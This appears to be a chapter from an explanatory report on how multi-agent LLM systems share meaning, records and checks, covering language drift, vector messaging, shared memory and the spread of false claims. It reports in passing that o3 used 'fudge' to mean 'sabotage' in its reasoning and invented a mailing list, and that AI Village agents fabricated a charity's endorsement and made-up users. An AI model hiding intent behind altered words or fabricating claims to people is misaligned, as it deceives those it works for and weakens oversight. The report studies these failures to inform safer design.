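A group can still change a label it has settled on. Flint Ashery and colleagues took groups that had settled on one letter and added agents that always used the other, whatever their partners did. The share of these agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% was a single agent in a group of 48 running Llama 3 70B. With Llama 3.1, groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents.

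The share of stubborn agents needed to overturn a convention also depends on their position in the network. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents whose choices followed probabilities taken from four models, including GPT-4o. Each agent could interact only with its neighbours. In one kind of network, a few agents, the hubs, had many more neighbours than the rest. The median share needed in that network was 3% when the stubborn agents were hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had few neighbours. For most of the models, conventions were also easier to overturn in networks than in groups where any agent could meet any other. Testing a vocabulary in a group where everyone talks to everyone may therefore overstate its stability.

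These simulations did not query the models live, and the agents chose between only two words. Still, many agent teams have an obvious hub, the lead agent that writes everyone's instructions, and a developer with limited time should test that agent's vocabulary first. Even an agent that isn't hostile would behave like a stubborn one if its instructions contained an outdated glossary. Developers might also benefit from the effect by having the lead agent always use the approved terms, though neither study tried this.

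A label that agents agree on among themselves is therefore not an anchor. A read-only glossary comes closer to being one if something checks whether the agents follow it.

### Why rewards pull language away from English

The agents in these games kept the same parameters throughout, but training can also change what words mean. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, agents are not penalized for sending messages that depart from ordinary language.

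Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, demonstrated this with two translation models that had already learned their languages. The sender turned a French sentence into an English message, and the receiver turned the message into German. The sender's reward was

R = log p(correct German | English message)

where p is the probability the receiver gives to the correct translation. The receiver kept learning as well. If the sender starts writing "dog" for a cat, and the receiver learns to translate "dog" as "Katze", the reward doesn't suffer.

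The researchers scored both languages with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | English message | German result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the models trained together | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Reward for the German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Added reward for probable English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Added rewards for probable English and for matching a picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

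With the plain reward, the German improved while the English deteriorated. The reward for probable English came from a separate language model trained on Wikipedia text, and it encourages fluency without checking meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of a message meant to convey two elephants and a lion, which could read "democracy is a political system" and still count as good English. The last reward used a photograph of the scene as an anchor, with a model judging how well the message fitted it.

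Another way to keep the English intact is to stop training the sender and train only the receiver. The English score then stayed at 27.2, but the German score reached only 22.4.

In this experiment, the constraints on language also improved the task score. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about the reasoning that current models write before they answer. They prove that when the reward depends only on the final answer, this reasoning can drift any distance from human language without lowering the reward. Training on example texts, by contrast, limits how far the model can drift. They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and conclude that legible reasoning may reduce performance.

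The second theorem proves less than that. It measures drift as the divergence of the model's whole output, including its answers, from human language, so becoming more confident in the right answer also counts as drift. If people split evenly between two answers to a question, a model that gives the right one a probability of 99% diverges by 1.6 nats, and one that gives it 99.99% diverges by 3.9 nats. The divergence grows without limit as the probability approaches 100%, even if the model explains itself in plain English.

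Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but argue that on problems people get wrong, a model that wrote typical human reasoning and then the right answer must be using the words in a changed sense. But the model could also reach the right answer by writing a better argument in ordinary words. They do cite some evidence of a tradeoff, from a report on the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero in which a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance.

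They report from their experiments that a model's language drifts most when it has to learn tasks it could not already do, and that separate training runs produce different habits even when they start from the same model and use the same data. Two agents trained from the same model may therefore use some words differently. This research concerns a model's own reasoning, not messages between agents, but the same training shapes both.

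Mismatches in meaning can be hard to spot. Schoenegger and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its written reasoning. A reader who didn't know this would think its plan was much milder than it was. A developer should therefore recertify important words whenever any agent's model changes, not only on a fixed schedule.

### Sending vectors instead of words

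Because agents can misunderstand each other's words, they might do better to exchange vectors directly. Vectors are the long lists of numbers that represent information inside a model. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 works on such methods. Some send the vectors from one layer of the model, while others send the key-value cache, the stored intermediate results that save a model from processing its earlier text again.

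The first argument for vectors is that text takes more computation. The sender has to write a message one token at a time, and the receiver has to process it all again. Choosing a token also discards information about the alternatives and how likely each one was. Liu estimates that a token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a single vector has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. That comparison overstates the advantage of vectors, because a message contains many tokens and much of a vector's capacity may carry nothing useful to the receiver.

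*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on household tasks in a text-based simulation. One model planned and another acted on the plan. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when the acting model was Qwen2.5-7B.

| What the acting model received | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's vectors | 70.5 | 65.4 |
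| The same plan as text | 64.3 | 62.4 |
| Random vectors with similar overall statistics | 65.7 | 64.9 |
| No message | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| Written plans, after training on such plans | 67.1 | 64.9 |

The vectors did best, but their advantage on new tasks over the fairest text comparison, in the bottom row, was only half a point. Random vectors did equally well on new tasks, so most of the gain over no message can't have come from what the planner wrote. With Llama 3.1 8B, the real vectors clearly beat the random ones on new tasks, 70.9% to 64.9%, but training on written plans did almost as well, at 70.8%. On a set of mathematics problems, training on written reasoning beat the vectors overall, 38.4% to 36.9%, though the vectors were slightly ahead on the hardest problems.

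The stronger result is speed. Du and colleagues trained the planner to compress its message to as few as eight vectors, which made communication up to 24 times faster with competitive results. How much a developer saves depends on the connection. By Liu's calculation, sending vectors pays only if

time saved > set-up time + message size/bandwidth + conversion time + insertion time

Suppose transferring a one-gigabyte cache saves two seconds of processing. Over a link that carries ten gigabytes a second, the transfer takes a tenth of a second. At a tenth of a gigabyte a second, it takes ten seconds, so sending text is faster.

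Agents that exchange vectors can also misunderstand each other. Liu warns that two models, especially if trained separately, can encode different things in vectors of the same length. This is the same problem as with "high-risk", but here nobody can read the message to find out what went wrong. Data left over from another session can also affect an agent's later replies without leaving a readable trace.

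*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) raises the further possibility that models use some distinctions for which people have no concept, and that these could spread among agents. Its formal argument shows that there are more possible distinctions than finite descriptions. The paper leaves it to experiments to determine whether trained models actually use any distinctions that people can't express.

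For now, vectors make most sense between two copies of the same model on the same machine, for intermediate steps that nobody needs to inspect. Text is better when the agents belong to different organisations or a person has to check the exchange. Liu also describes a compromise in which a short readable statement accompanies the vectors. The software has to tie the two together, or the statement might not match what the vectors convey.

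### Fixed formats and shared definitions

A more cautious remedy is to restrict what agents can write. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a standards body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) developed a language for messages between programs. The sender labels every message with the kind of act it is, such as "inform", "request" or "refuse". The sender can also name an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relations between them, which the receiver uses to interpret the content.

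FIPA defined its communicative acts partly by what the sender believes and intends. For example, an agent should "inform" another of something only if it believes that thing is true. Nobody can check the sender's beliefs by looking at the message. People must also write an ontology for every subject the agents discuss and keep it up to date.

Current protocols do less to define meaning. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises how a model's software finds and calls outside tools, and what form the inputs take. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from 2025, lets agents built with different software describe their abilities, exchange messages and report whether a task is finished. Both protocols prevent misunderstandings about form, such as which field holds the date, but messages can still contain free text whose words the protocols don't define.

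A fixed format can keep an agent in its role, as the two-field response did against echoing, but it doesn't settle what "high-risk" means. Even if the format allows only "low", "medium" or "high", each agent can draw the lines differently. Having the agents send the facts behind the label is safer. For payments, they could report the amount, the age of the account and the number of earlier complaints, and ordinary software could then apply the policy's definition. The agents could still get a fact wrong, but they would no longer decide what counts as high risk.

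## Keeping a shared written record

Agreed definitions help agents understand messages, but agents also need to know what the group has already decided and done. If that information exists only in messages, each agent holds its own copy, and the copies diverge when agents summarize them. A shared written record keeps one copy outside any agent's context. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the record becomes common ground once the agents have read it and can assume that the others have too.

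The record can be a forum, a task list, or a code repository, which stores files and their change history. It can also be a blackboard, a workspace where agents post partial results and read each other's. The blackboard goes back to Hearsay-II, an early speech-understanding program in which specialist modules worked on a shared draft of the solution. In *Instant Software Factories* (2026), the agents' only memory is a shared board. Some agents test the software and post the problems they find, others fix them, and review agents decide which fixes to accept.

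Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested how much depends on the record being shared. Two of the four agents in each run each held half of a calculation. For example, one could work out 34 and the other 39, and both had to report the product, 1,326. They couldn't send messages, and their instructions didn't mention other agents, but each could save intermediate results in a store. When the agents shared a store, both reported the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment. When the stores were private, the two agents never both reported the right answer.

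Agents running GPT-6 Astra rarely read each other's entries unless the instructions told them to check the store again. When the instructions included the words "check your workspace again before submitting", they read another agent's entry in all 50 runs. Without those words, they did so in only 1 run out of 50. They had looked once at the start, found the store empty, and did not look again after their partner had written to it. A developer who sets up a shared record should therefore also specify when agents must reread it.

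### Four design choices

A developer first has to decide who may write to the record. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) notes that when every agent can write to it directly, findings reach the others without passing through a coordinator, and the work continues if one agent stops. But agents may duplicate work or get stuck in a loop of replying to each other's posts. The guide recommends stopping conditions, such as a time limit or a set number of cycles without new findings. A reasonable division is to let every agent add findings but give one person control of the goals, policies and definitions.

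Designers must also decide whether agents can change existing entries. In one of Abrahamsson and colleagues' runs, two agents with different problems both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", so the second agent's 77 replaced the first agent's 52. The first agent noticed that 77 was wrong for its problem, but such a mistake would be harder to spot in a long report. An append-only record, like the public ledger of word tests, avoids such losses but leaves outdated entries beside current ones. A compromise is to have each new entry mark the one it replaces, so that agents normally see only current entries but can still look up older ones.

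Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe a commercial service that works this way. Each entry records its writer, time and source, who may read it, and which entry it replaces. In a test of 50 chains, where each entry was derived from the one before, the service traced every chain back through the correct writers. The researchers did not compare the service with any other system, and several of them work for the company behind it.

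They did find a fault. A filter rejected new entries that closely resembled existing ones, and it ran before the check for contradictions. A filter like this can discard a correction as a duplicate, because "refunds within 14 days" closely resembles "refunds within 30 days".

Entries also need version marks. A number or timestamp is enough for a policy. Software teams use version control, in which agents work on separate branches and then open a pull request, a proposal to merge a branch into the main version. If two branches change the same lines differently, the software reports a conflict, and someone has to reconcile them. The software can't detect contradictions in meaning between changes that merge without a conflict.

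Finally, agents have to learn that something has changed. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific team whose shared repository did not highlight changes and whose members did not always check it. In Lindley and colleagues' own project, agents consulted the written goals first, although the team's thinking had since changed in meetings. The repository also held transcripts of those meetings, but there were 186 of them. Both case studies involve mixed teams of people and agents, but agents working without people would face the same problem.

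### A stale copy

Suppose five agents handle refund requests for a shop. Version 3 of the policy allows refunds up to 30 days after purchase. At noon the manager replaces it with version 4, which allows 14 days. Three agents read the policy before every decision, but the other two copied it into their notes that morning and keep using the copy.

Each agent handles 20 requests an hour, and a quarter of the requests concern purchases between 15 and 30 days old. By four o'clock, the two agents with the old copy have handled 160 requests and approved 40 refunds that the new policy forbids. The other three have refused 60 customers with purchases of the same age. All five agents report that they are following the refund policy, so their messages show no disagreement. The 40 approvals are now in the log, where another agent could treat them as precedents.

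Rereading the policy more often reduces the number of wrong refunds. If all five agents reread it once an hour at different times, each uses the old version for half an hour on average, which produces about 12 wrong refunds in total. Checking the version whenever an agent requests a refund works better. Each request includes the version number the agent used, and the payment software rejects any request based on version 3 after noon. The agent then has to read version 4 and decide again.

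An agent could still cite version 4 while applying the 30-day rule from earlier in its context. For a rule this simple, the payment software should check the purchase date itself. The version numbers would still let the manager find the 40 refunds afterwards.

Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, call the consistency of agents' shared memory the field's most pressing open challenge.

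### Shared records compared with messages

Agents need a shared record when they have no other way to communicate, but there is little evidence that it generally works better than messages. The most direct comparison, *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), divided the data for 30 computing tasks, such as finding a maximum or sorting a list, among teams of 2 to 100 agents. The agents decided what to share and used either direct messages, broadcasts to the whole team, or a shared file system. The table gives success rates in percent.

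| Model | Direct messages | Broadcasts | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9 | 40.4 | 31.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3 | 14.4 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |

For every model, one of the two kinds of messaging worked better than the shared files. Liu and colleagues write that the files consistently did worse than broadcasts, but their figures show this only for DeepSeek. The agents often had much of the information they needed but failed to combine it, or they answered too soon. In one run, an agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. The three models date from 2025, so stronger ones may do better.

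Blackboards have done better in other studies, though the shared record may not be the reason. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a main agent had to find the answers to questions in a large collection of files. It either assigned searches to helper agents by name or posted requests on a blackboard for any helper to answer. The blackboard raised the average score from 24.0% to 28.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 27.6% to 31.4% with Claude 4 Opus, at about 1.8 times the cost per question. But the helpers could not see one another's answers, so the experiment tested whether helpers should volunteer, not whether agents benefit from reading one another's work.

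*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) describes a system whose agents had no memories of their own. They posted all their messages on a shared blackboard and read one another's work there. The system averaged 81.7% on six sets of questions, compared with 80.6% for the best multi-agent rival in the main comparison and 80.1% for a single Qwen model reasoning step by step. On a set of mathematics problems, it used 4.7 million tokens, while that rival used 5.5 million. Much of the reduction in tokens came from a controller that chose which agents acted in each round; without it, token use roughly tripled or quadrupled. Han and Zhang acknowledge that a direct comparison between a shared pool and separate memories is still missing.

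They also tested whether to delete redundant messages or only mark them as redundant. Deleting them gave slightly higher accuracy on all three sets tested, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. The difference is between one and nine questions per set, so it is only weak support for keeping a blackboard short.

Anthropic had AI agents search 15 software projects for security flaws, and compared agents that shared a forum with agents that worked alone. The 45 agents with a forum, running Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. However, the independent agents had instructions to search only the core code, and in that code the two methods found about as many flaws per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the two methods could complement each other.

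### Building a game with a forum and a repository

The agents looking for flaws could work largely separately, but those building Anthropic's fantasy game had to make their parts fit together. Groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours, each agent on its own virtual machine, and shared a forum and a repository. One prompt let the agents form their own teams, another prescribed the teams, and a third made one agent the CEO. The choice of prompt mattered much less than the choice of model.

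With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of pull requests merged into the main version fell steeply as the groups grew. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 requests with Sonnet and 980 with Opus, and closed few of them. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but largely because their agents kept to their own files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. For each file an agent worked on, the score takes the proportion that other agents wrote, then averages these proportions, giving more weight to files where the agent wrote a larger part. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another. Its score is

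(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18

A score near zero means the agent hardly touched files it shared with others. Only Sonnet 5 combined a fairly high score with a high merge rate.

Dividing up the files is a legitimate way to avoid conflicts, and it may be the best way when the parts are independent. But a developer who tracked only the merge rate could mistake this division for collaboration. A merge also shows only that a change entered the main version, not that the result was good, and the games were poor with every model.

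A record can't coordinate agents that act before anyone has written in it. For example, the 18 agents (out of 30) that chose the same branch name had all come online at the same time. The software could prevent this clash without any discussion by adding each agent's number to the name.

The agents that flooded the job queue could coordinate only through the queue itself, which in one run accepted only 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but did not report testing one. A request limit enforced by the queue would not depend on agents reading or following the rules.

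### What the AI Village remembers

The AI Village, a project of AI Digest, provides a longer record of agents using shared documents. The agents have their own computers, a group chat and access to services such as Google Docs, and they pursue goals that change every week or so. Observers can follow an error from one file to the next, although the project is not a controlled experiment. Kozobarich (2026) reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that 27 agents now work there eight hours a day.

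After about 40 actions, each agent adds what it wants to keep to a private memory file, and condenses the file when it gets too long. This process tends to preserve files and decisions but lose doubts. One agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, wrote, "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle." During a session, agents often catch a false memory by checking their action logs, but after several summaries, the only record left may be a note such as "I verified before reporting."

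The agents also write onboarding guides and lists of lessons, then fail to show them to newcomers and learn the same lessons again. When AI Digest asked them to improve their memories in May 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 found that its notes had worked well for tracking unfinished tasks but not for enforcing rules. It had sent duplicate feedback despite a rule against this in its memory, according to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026). An agent running GPT-5.5 then wrote a script to block duplicates by requiring a short form before each chat message.

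Shared files can also make something an agent made up look real. In 2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told a Claude Sonnet agent to look it up. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the Sonnet agent created an empty file with the list's name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contents, although several people told them in the chat that the list had never existed. The file was still there, and deleting it or renaming it to make clear that no list existed might have ended the search sooner.

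A correct entry doesn't always prevent an error either. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how agents asked charities to adopt a tool for checking eligibility for benefits. One charity, Heifer International, sent two replies, both rejections. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool, which it called "social proof". Another agent, running Claude Opus 4.1, had both this claim and the rejection it had itself received in its memory file. That agent then wrote emails claiming that the charity was deploying the tool globally.

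The false note is probably only part of the explanation, because the agents later invented users and endorsements without any such note when they promoted a puzzle game. Still, the file contained the evidence against the claim, and nothing required the agent to compare the two entries before sending an email.

### Why repetition in a record proves little

Suppose an agent has to choose between two equally likely answers, and its choice is right 80% of the time. It writes the answer in the shared record, and four other agents copy it into their reports. The record now contains five matching statements, but the chance that they are right is still 80%. If five agents had each worked out the answer independently, with the same accuracy, and all had agreed, the chance would be

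0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) = 0.999

A later reader can't distinguish these cases unless each entry includes its source. An entry marked "copied from entry 12" adds no evidence that the figure is right, but one marked "recalculated from the sales file" may. Even recalculations are less independent than they look if all five agents run on the same model, because the agents may make the same mistake.

The same applies to version control. It can prove that an agent wrote a sentence on Tuesday and that nobody has changed it since, but whether the sentence is true depends on evidence from outside the group. An entry should therefore link to that evidence where it exists, and otherwise carry a label such as "unverified" that summaries have to keep. Invented placeholder data needs a more durable label, because o3 repeatedly made up plausible details in the AI Village, and Tekofsky suspects it later forgot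 they were fake. An account name such as "FAKE-alex-doe" would still look invented after a summary had dropped the explanation.

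## Checking claims against sources outside the conversation

A link from a record to its evidence helps only if the evidence is sound. An agent checking whether children under twelve travel free could consult the bus company's fare table, an old leaflet, or a web page that another agent may have posted last week.

### Ranking sources by how easily agents can change them

An outside source is a stronger anchor the harder it is for the agents to influence. The table runs from strongest to weakest.

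| Source | Example for the bus guide | How agents could still influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements and program results | The fare a ticket machine charges | Choosing what to measure or which result to report |
| Tests | A program that compares the guide's fares with the fare table | Editing the test |
| Curated databases | The bus company's fare table | Changing entries, if they have permission |
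| Retrieved documents | A leaflet in the charity's files | Choosing the search terms, quoting selectively |
| Open web pages | A forum post about fares | Writing the page |

Permissions can change a source's place in this ranking. A fare table that the agents can edit is no better than the forum post. The ranking also doesn't measure accuracy. A fare table can be out of date, and a test covers only what its author thought of.

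*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the case at the bottom of the table. One agent's fabrication enters a shared environment, a second agent treats it as real, others adapt to that, and the fabrication comes to look like established fact. The AI Village's empty mailing-list file followed this pattern.

Retrieved documents can mislead agents that are otherwise working properly. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models questions, each with a passage of text. A false passage about the question lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while an irrelevant passage usually lowered it by at most 6. Search tools are designed to find relevant passages, so any false ones they return are likely to be the more harmful kind.

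### Why a better judge may not help

A model judge that reads the conversation is easier to set up than a check against the outside world. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested whether a strong judge is enough without such a check. Their agent worked in repeated cycles on a task whose success depended on simulated users the agent could not reach. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. When the agent's own verdict decided which changes to keep, later changes made the result 19% worse than its best.

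The strong judge read the full product, the latest change and its own earlier verdicts. Even so, 44% of the changes it accepted made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the judge could tell from the product whether it met the specification, the same judge made no false approvals. So a judge given the fare table could check the guide's fares, but it couldn't tell from the text whether new residents find the guide useful.

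Detailed feedback from the evaluator with access to the simulated users made little difference. The average result was 113.0 when the agent received the measurements and 110.0 when it received only "accepted" or "rejected". Park and Choi describe the experiment as a pilot and have not yet tested whether the results hold for other models and tasks.

### How to run a check

Checking every sentence takes too long, so a developer needs a rule for when to check. *MAD-Fact* (2025) describes three rules for agents that debate whether a text is accurate:

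- Each agent decides whether to search, depending on how confident it is.
- The agents must debate from retrieved references in the second round.
- The agents must search before the second round only if they disagreed in the first.

Checking only when an agent is unsure is unlikely to catch the false age limit, because an agent that has misread a table has no reason to doubt its reading. Checking only when agents disagree takes fewer searches but misses errors they all share, which are likely when they run on the same model. A safer rule is to check any specific number, date, name or reported action before another agent builds on it, and again before it leaves the group.

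An agent shouldn't be the only one to check its own claim. Ordinary software can compare a fare with a table, and another agent can check claims that need interpretation. That agent should receive the claim and access to the source, but not the whole discussion, which might persuade it before it looks at the source.

The result of a check has to reach the agents while they can still use it. Becker and colleagues added a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before three debating agents voted. It changed 2% to 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy for two models on moral questions. The researchers attribute this to timing, because the agents had already stated their solutions. Another possible reason is that the verifier only added one more message from a model, which may have had no more information than the debaters. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), agents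 search the web and a curated collection for new evidence throughout the debate, rather than only at the start.

A useful result quotes the relevant passage, gives its source and date, and states whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. Failing to find support is different from finding that a claim is false.

When a source contradicts a claim, the developer's software should also look for everything that depended on that claim. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count an agent as having adopted a false claim if the agent's conclusion would fail without the claim, even if the agent never repeats it. A search for the words "under twelve" would miss such cases. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking where claims came from and keeping unverified ones out of memory.

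Sources sometimes disagree. Suppose the fare table gives an age limit of five and the leaflet gives twelve. The checker should first compare their dates and scope, because the leaflet may describe last year's fares or a different bus company. If both are supposed to describe the same fare today, the checker should use the one closer to the company's charging system. The leaflet and ten web pages that copied it count as one source. If the conflict remains, the guide should leave the limit out until someone has asked the company.

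### One false statement in a chain of five agents

Suppose five agents produce the guide in turn. The first reads the fare table, and the others summarise, write, edit and lay out the text. Each of the four handovers has a 5% chance of introducing an error, the errors are independent, and no agent corrects one. The chance that the finished guide contains at least one error is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185

or about 19%.

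Adding one check that catches 80% of the errors already present lowers the probability that an earlier handover leaves an error behind from 0.05 to 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The probability for a later handover stays at 0.05.

| When the check happens | Chance of an error in the finished guide |
|---|---|
| Never | 18.5% |
| After the first handover | 15.1% |
| After the second | 11.5% |
| After the third | 7.8% |
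| After the fourth | 3.9% |

A check in the last position looks best in the table because earlier checks can't catch errors made after them. But the table shows only whether an error survives, and a late check can leave far more to repair.

Say the summary changes the age limit for free travel from "under five" to "under twelve". The writer then calculates the fare for two adults and two children aged seven and nine. If adults pay $2 and children $1, the total should be $6, but the writer gets $4. The editor moves this example to the top of the page. Checking the summary would have meant correcting one number, but a check on the finished guide may correct the age limit and miss the $4 total.

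Two checks, one on the summary and one at the end, lower the chance that an error survives to about 3.2% if their misses are independent. The gain over a single final check is small because only errors from the first handover go through both checks. If the final check misses everything the earlier one missed, the chance stays at 3.9%. The second check should therefore use a different method or source where possible.

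### When agents keep reading one another

In a group discussion, a false claim can return to the agents that started it. Xie and colleagues model this with

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β × sⱼ(t))]

Here sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t, β is the chance that one message persuades a reader, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim. The product Π runs over the agents whose messages agent i reads.

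While few agents hold the claim, the number holding it is multiplied each round by roughly 1 − δ + βρ. Here δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it that round, β is the chance that a message persuades a given reader, and ρ depends on who reads whom. If every agent reads every other, ρ is the number of partners each agent has. With six agents, ρ is 5, so even if a message persuades only one reader in ten (β = 0.1), the claim spreads unless agents drop it at least half the time.

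Fitted to experiments with four communication structures, the model gave β values from 0.37 to 0.92 and δ values no higher than 0.025. By the end, 82% to 100% of the agents held the claim. In this model, an outside check works by raising δ, which the agents barely did on their own. The growth factor doesn't show how far an error will spread in a one-way chain, where ρ is zero because no message comes back, but an error can still reach the last agent.

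Xie and colleagues also built software that traces claims through the messages and intervenes when necessary. It kept the false claim out of the final state in at least 89% of runs. The researchers planted these claims themselves, so the results don't show how often agents make such errors unprompted.

### Chains in which errors become rarer

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found fewer hallucinations towards the end of a chain of agents, in which each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B.

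The researchers split each answer into single claims, compared the claims with reference facts and had a model judge them. In the three-agent chains, the hallucination score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the third, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

The researchers also followed claims from one answer to the next. They classed 35% as corrected, 19% as weakened, 21% as false claims that survived and 7% as false claims that got worse. Another 11% disappeared, and in 4% of cases an agent spoiled or needlessly removed something true.

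An agent can improve its score by deleting claims, without making its answer more accurate. The part of the score based on reference facts gives the worst possible mark to a claim with no close match among those facts, so a correct but unusual detail lowers the score.

A larger problem with the main comparison is that the drop in score mixes the effect of correction with the effect of changing models. GPT-5.3 must always have gone first and Llama last, because GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for first agents to six decimal places, and Llama's equals the score for third agents. A separate test that varied the order helps to distinguish the two effects. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it went first. This suggests that somewhat more than half of the drop came from reading and revising earlier answers.

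The chain calculation above assumes that no agent corrects anything, so it is too pessimistic for chains like these. Still, a fifth of the tracked claims were false claims that the next agent left uncorrected.

### Groups in which planted errors spread

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, from the same Montréal laboratory, examined groups instead of chains. Six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, while the experimenter planted false claims or corrupted the verifier.

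The share of false claims was 9.1% when the agents sat in a ring and read only their neighbours, 12.6% when everyone read everyone, and 13.9% when a few well-connected agents acted as hubs. Without a defence, the share rose from 8.2% after one round of discussion to 16.1% after ten, and from 9.4% with three agents to 15.7% with twelve.

The study tested three defences separately and together.

| Defence | Accuracy | False claims |
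|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 11.8% |
| Less weight for agents with more false claims | 83.6% | 9.7% |
| External verification of claims | 84.4% | 8.9% |
| Temporary exclusion of unreliable agents | 82.9% | 10.4% |
| All three | 86.7% | 7.2% |

Verification was the most effective single defence, but it depends on an accurate verifier. When the experimenter randomly altered 30% of the verdicts, 11.9% of claims were still false under the full defence, about the same as with no defence. With 40% altered, 14.2% were false, which is worse than not checking. A verifier biased towards accepting false claims did more damage than any other attack, reducing accuracy to 75%. Developers should therefore measure a verifier's error rate on claims already known to be true or false before relying on it.

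It isn't clear how much this verifier relied on sources outside the conversation. The paper calls the verification external, but lists retrieval and external knowledge sources as future work. The hallucination rate also depends on automated verification, so errors the verifier misses could make the defence look better than it is. Two people checked 1,000 claims and agreed with the verifier on about 93%, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

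The spread of false claims came largely from the planted errors. In clean runs, where no errors were planted, false claims did not multiply. One table shows them decreasing slightly over the discussion, and another shows no change. The paper also gives the share of false claims in clean runs as both 1.8% and 0.6%, and it reports 31,608 agent outputs, although six agents answering 1,317 questions over five rounds would produce 39,510 even without repetitions. The ranking of the defences is plausible, but a developer shouldn't expect the same percentages.

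### Does outside evidence improve coherence, accuracy or both?

The evidence that outside sources improve accuracy is better than the evidence that they improve coherence. In *Hallucination Cascade*, a single model given retrieved documents scored 0.815 for accuracy, compared with 0.792 for a single model without them and 0.769 for the three-agent chain. A second table lists the retrieval score as 0.798, still the highest. The quality score, which includes coherence, rose with retrieval in one table and fell in the other.

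*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* includes a comparison with KnowHalu, an existing method that checks claims against outside evidence. KnowHalu slightly raised both accuracy, from 81.2% to 84.1%, and semantic consistency, from 0.784 to 0.814. The accuracy result matters more because agents can be consistent about something false.

Evidence can also spread from one agent to the rest. Becker and colleagues gave a true and relevant passage to one agent in a group of three. On common-sense questions, this produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three. A false passage given to one agent caused only 25% to 28% of the loss from misinforming all three. The gap was smaller on factual questions, and for one model there was none. So a developer may not need every agent to search, provided the one that does shares what it finds.

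None of these discussions ran for more than ten rounds. Kong and colleagues, whose conversations lasted up to 1,000 rounds, call for adding new data and perspectives to such systems, but they did not test relevant documents or human contributions. It is still unknown whether new human material would keep a very long conversation varied and accurate. The obvious experiment would compare relevant documents with the random text that failed in their study.

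### Liars and lone witnesses

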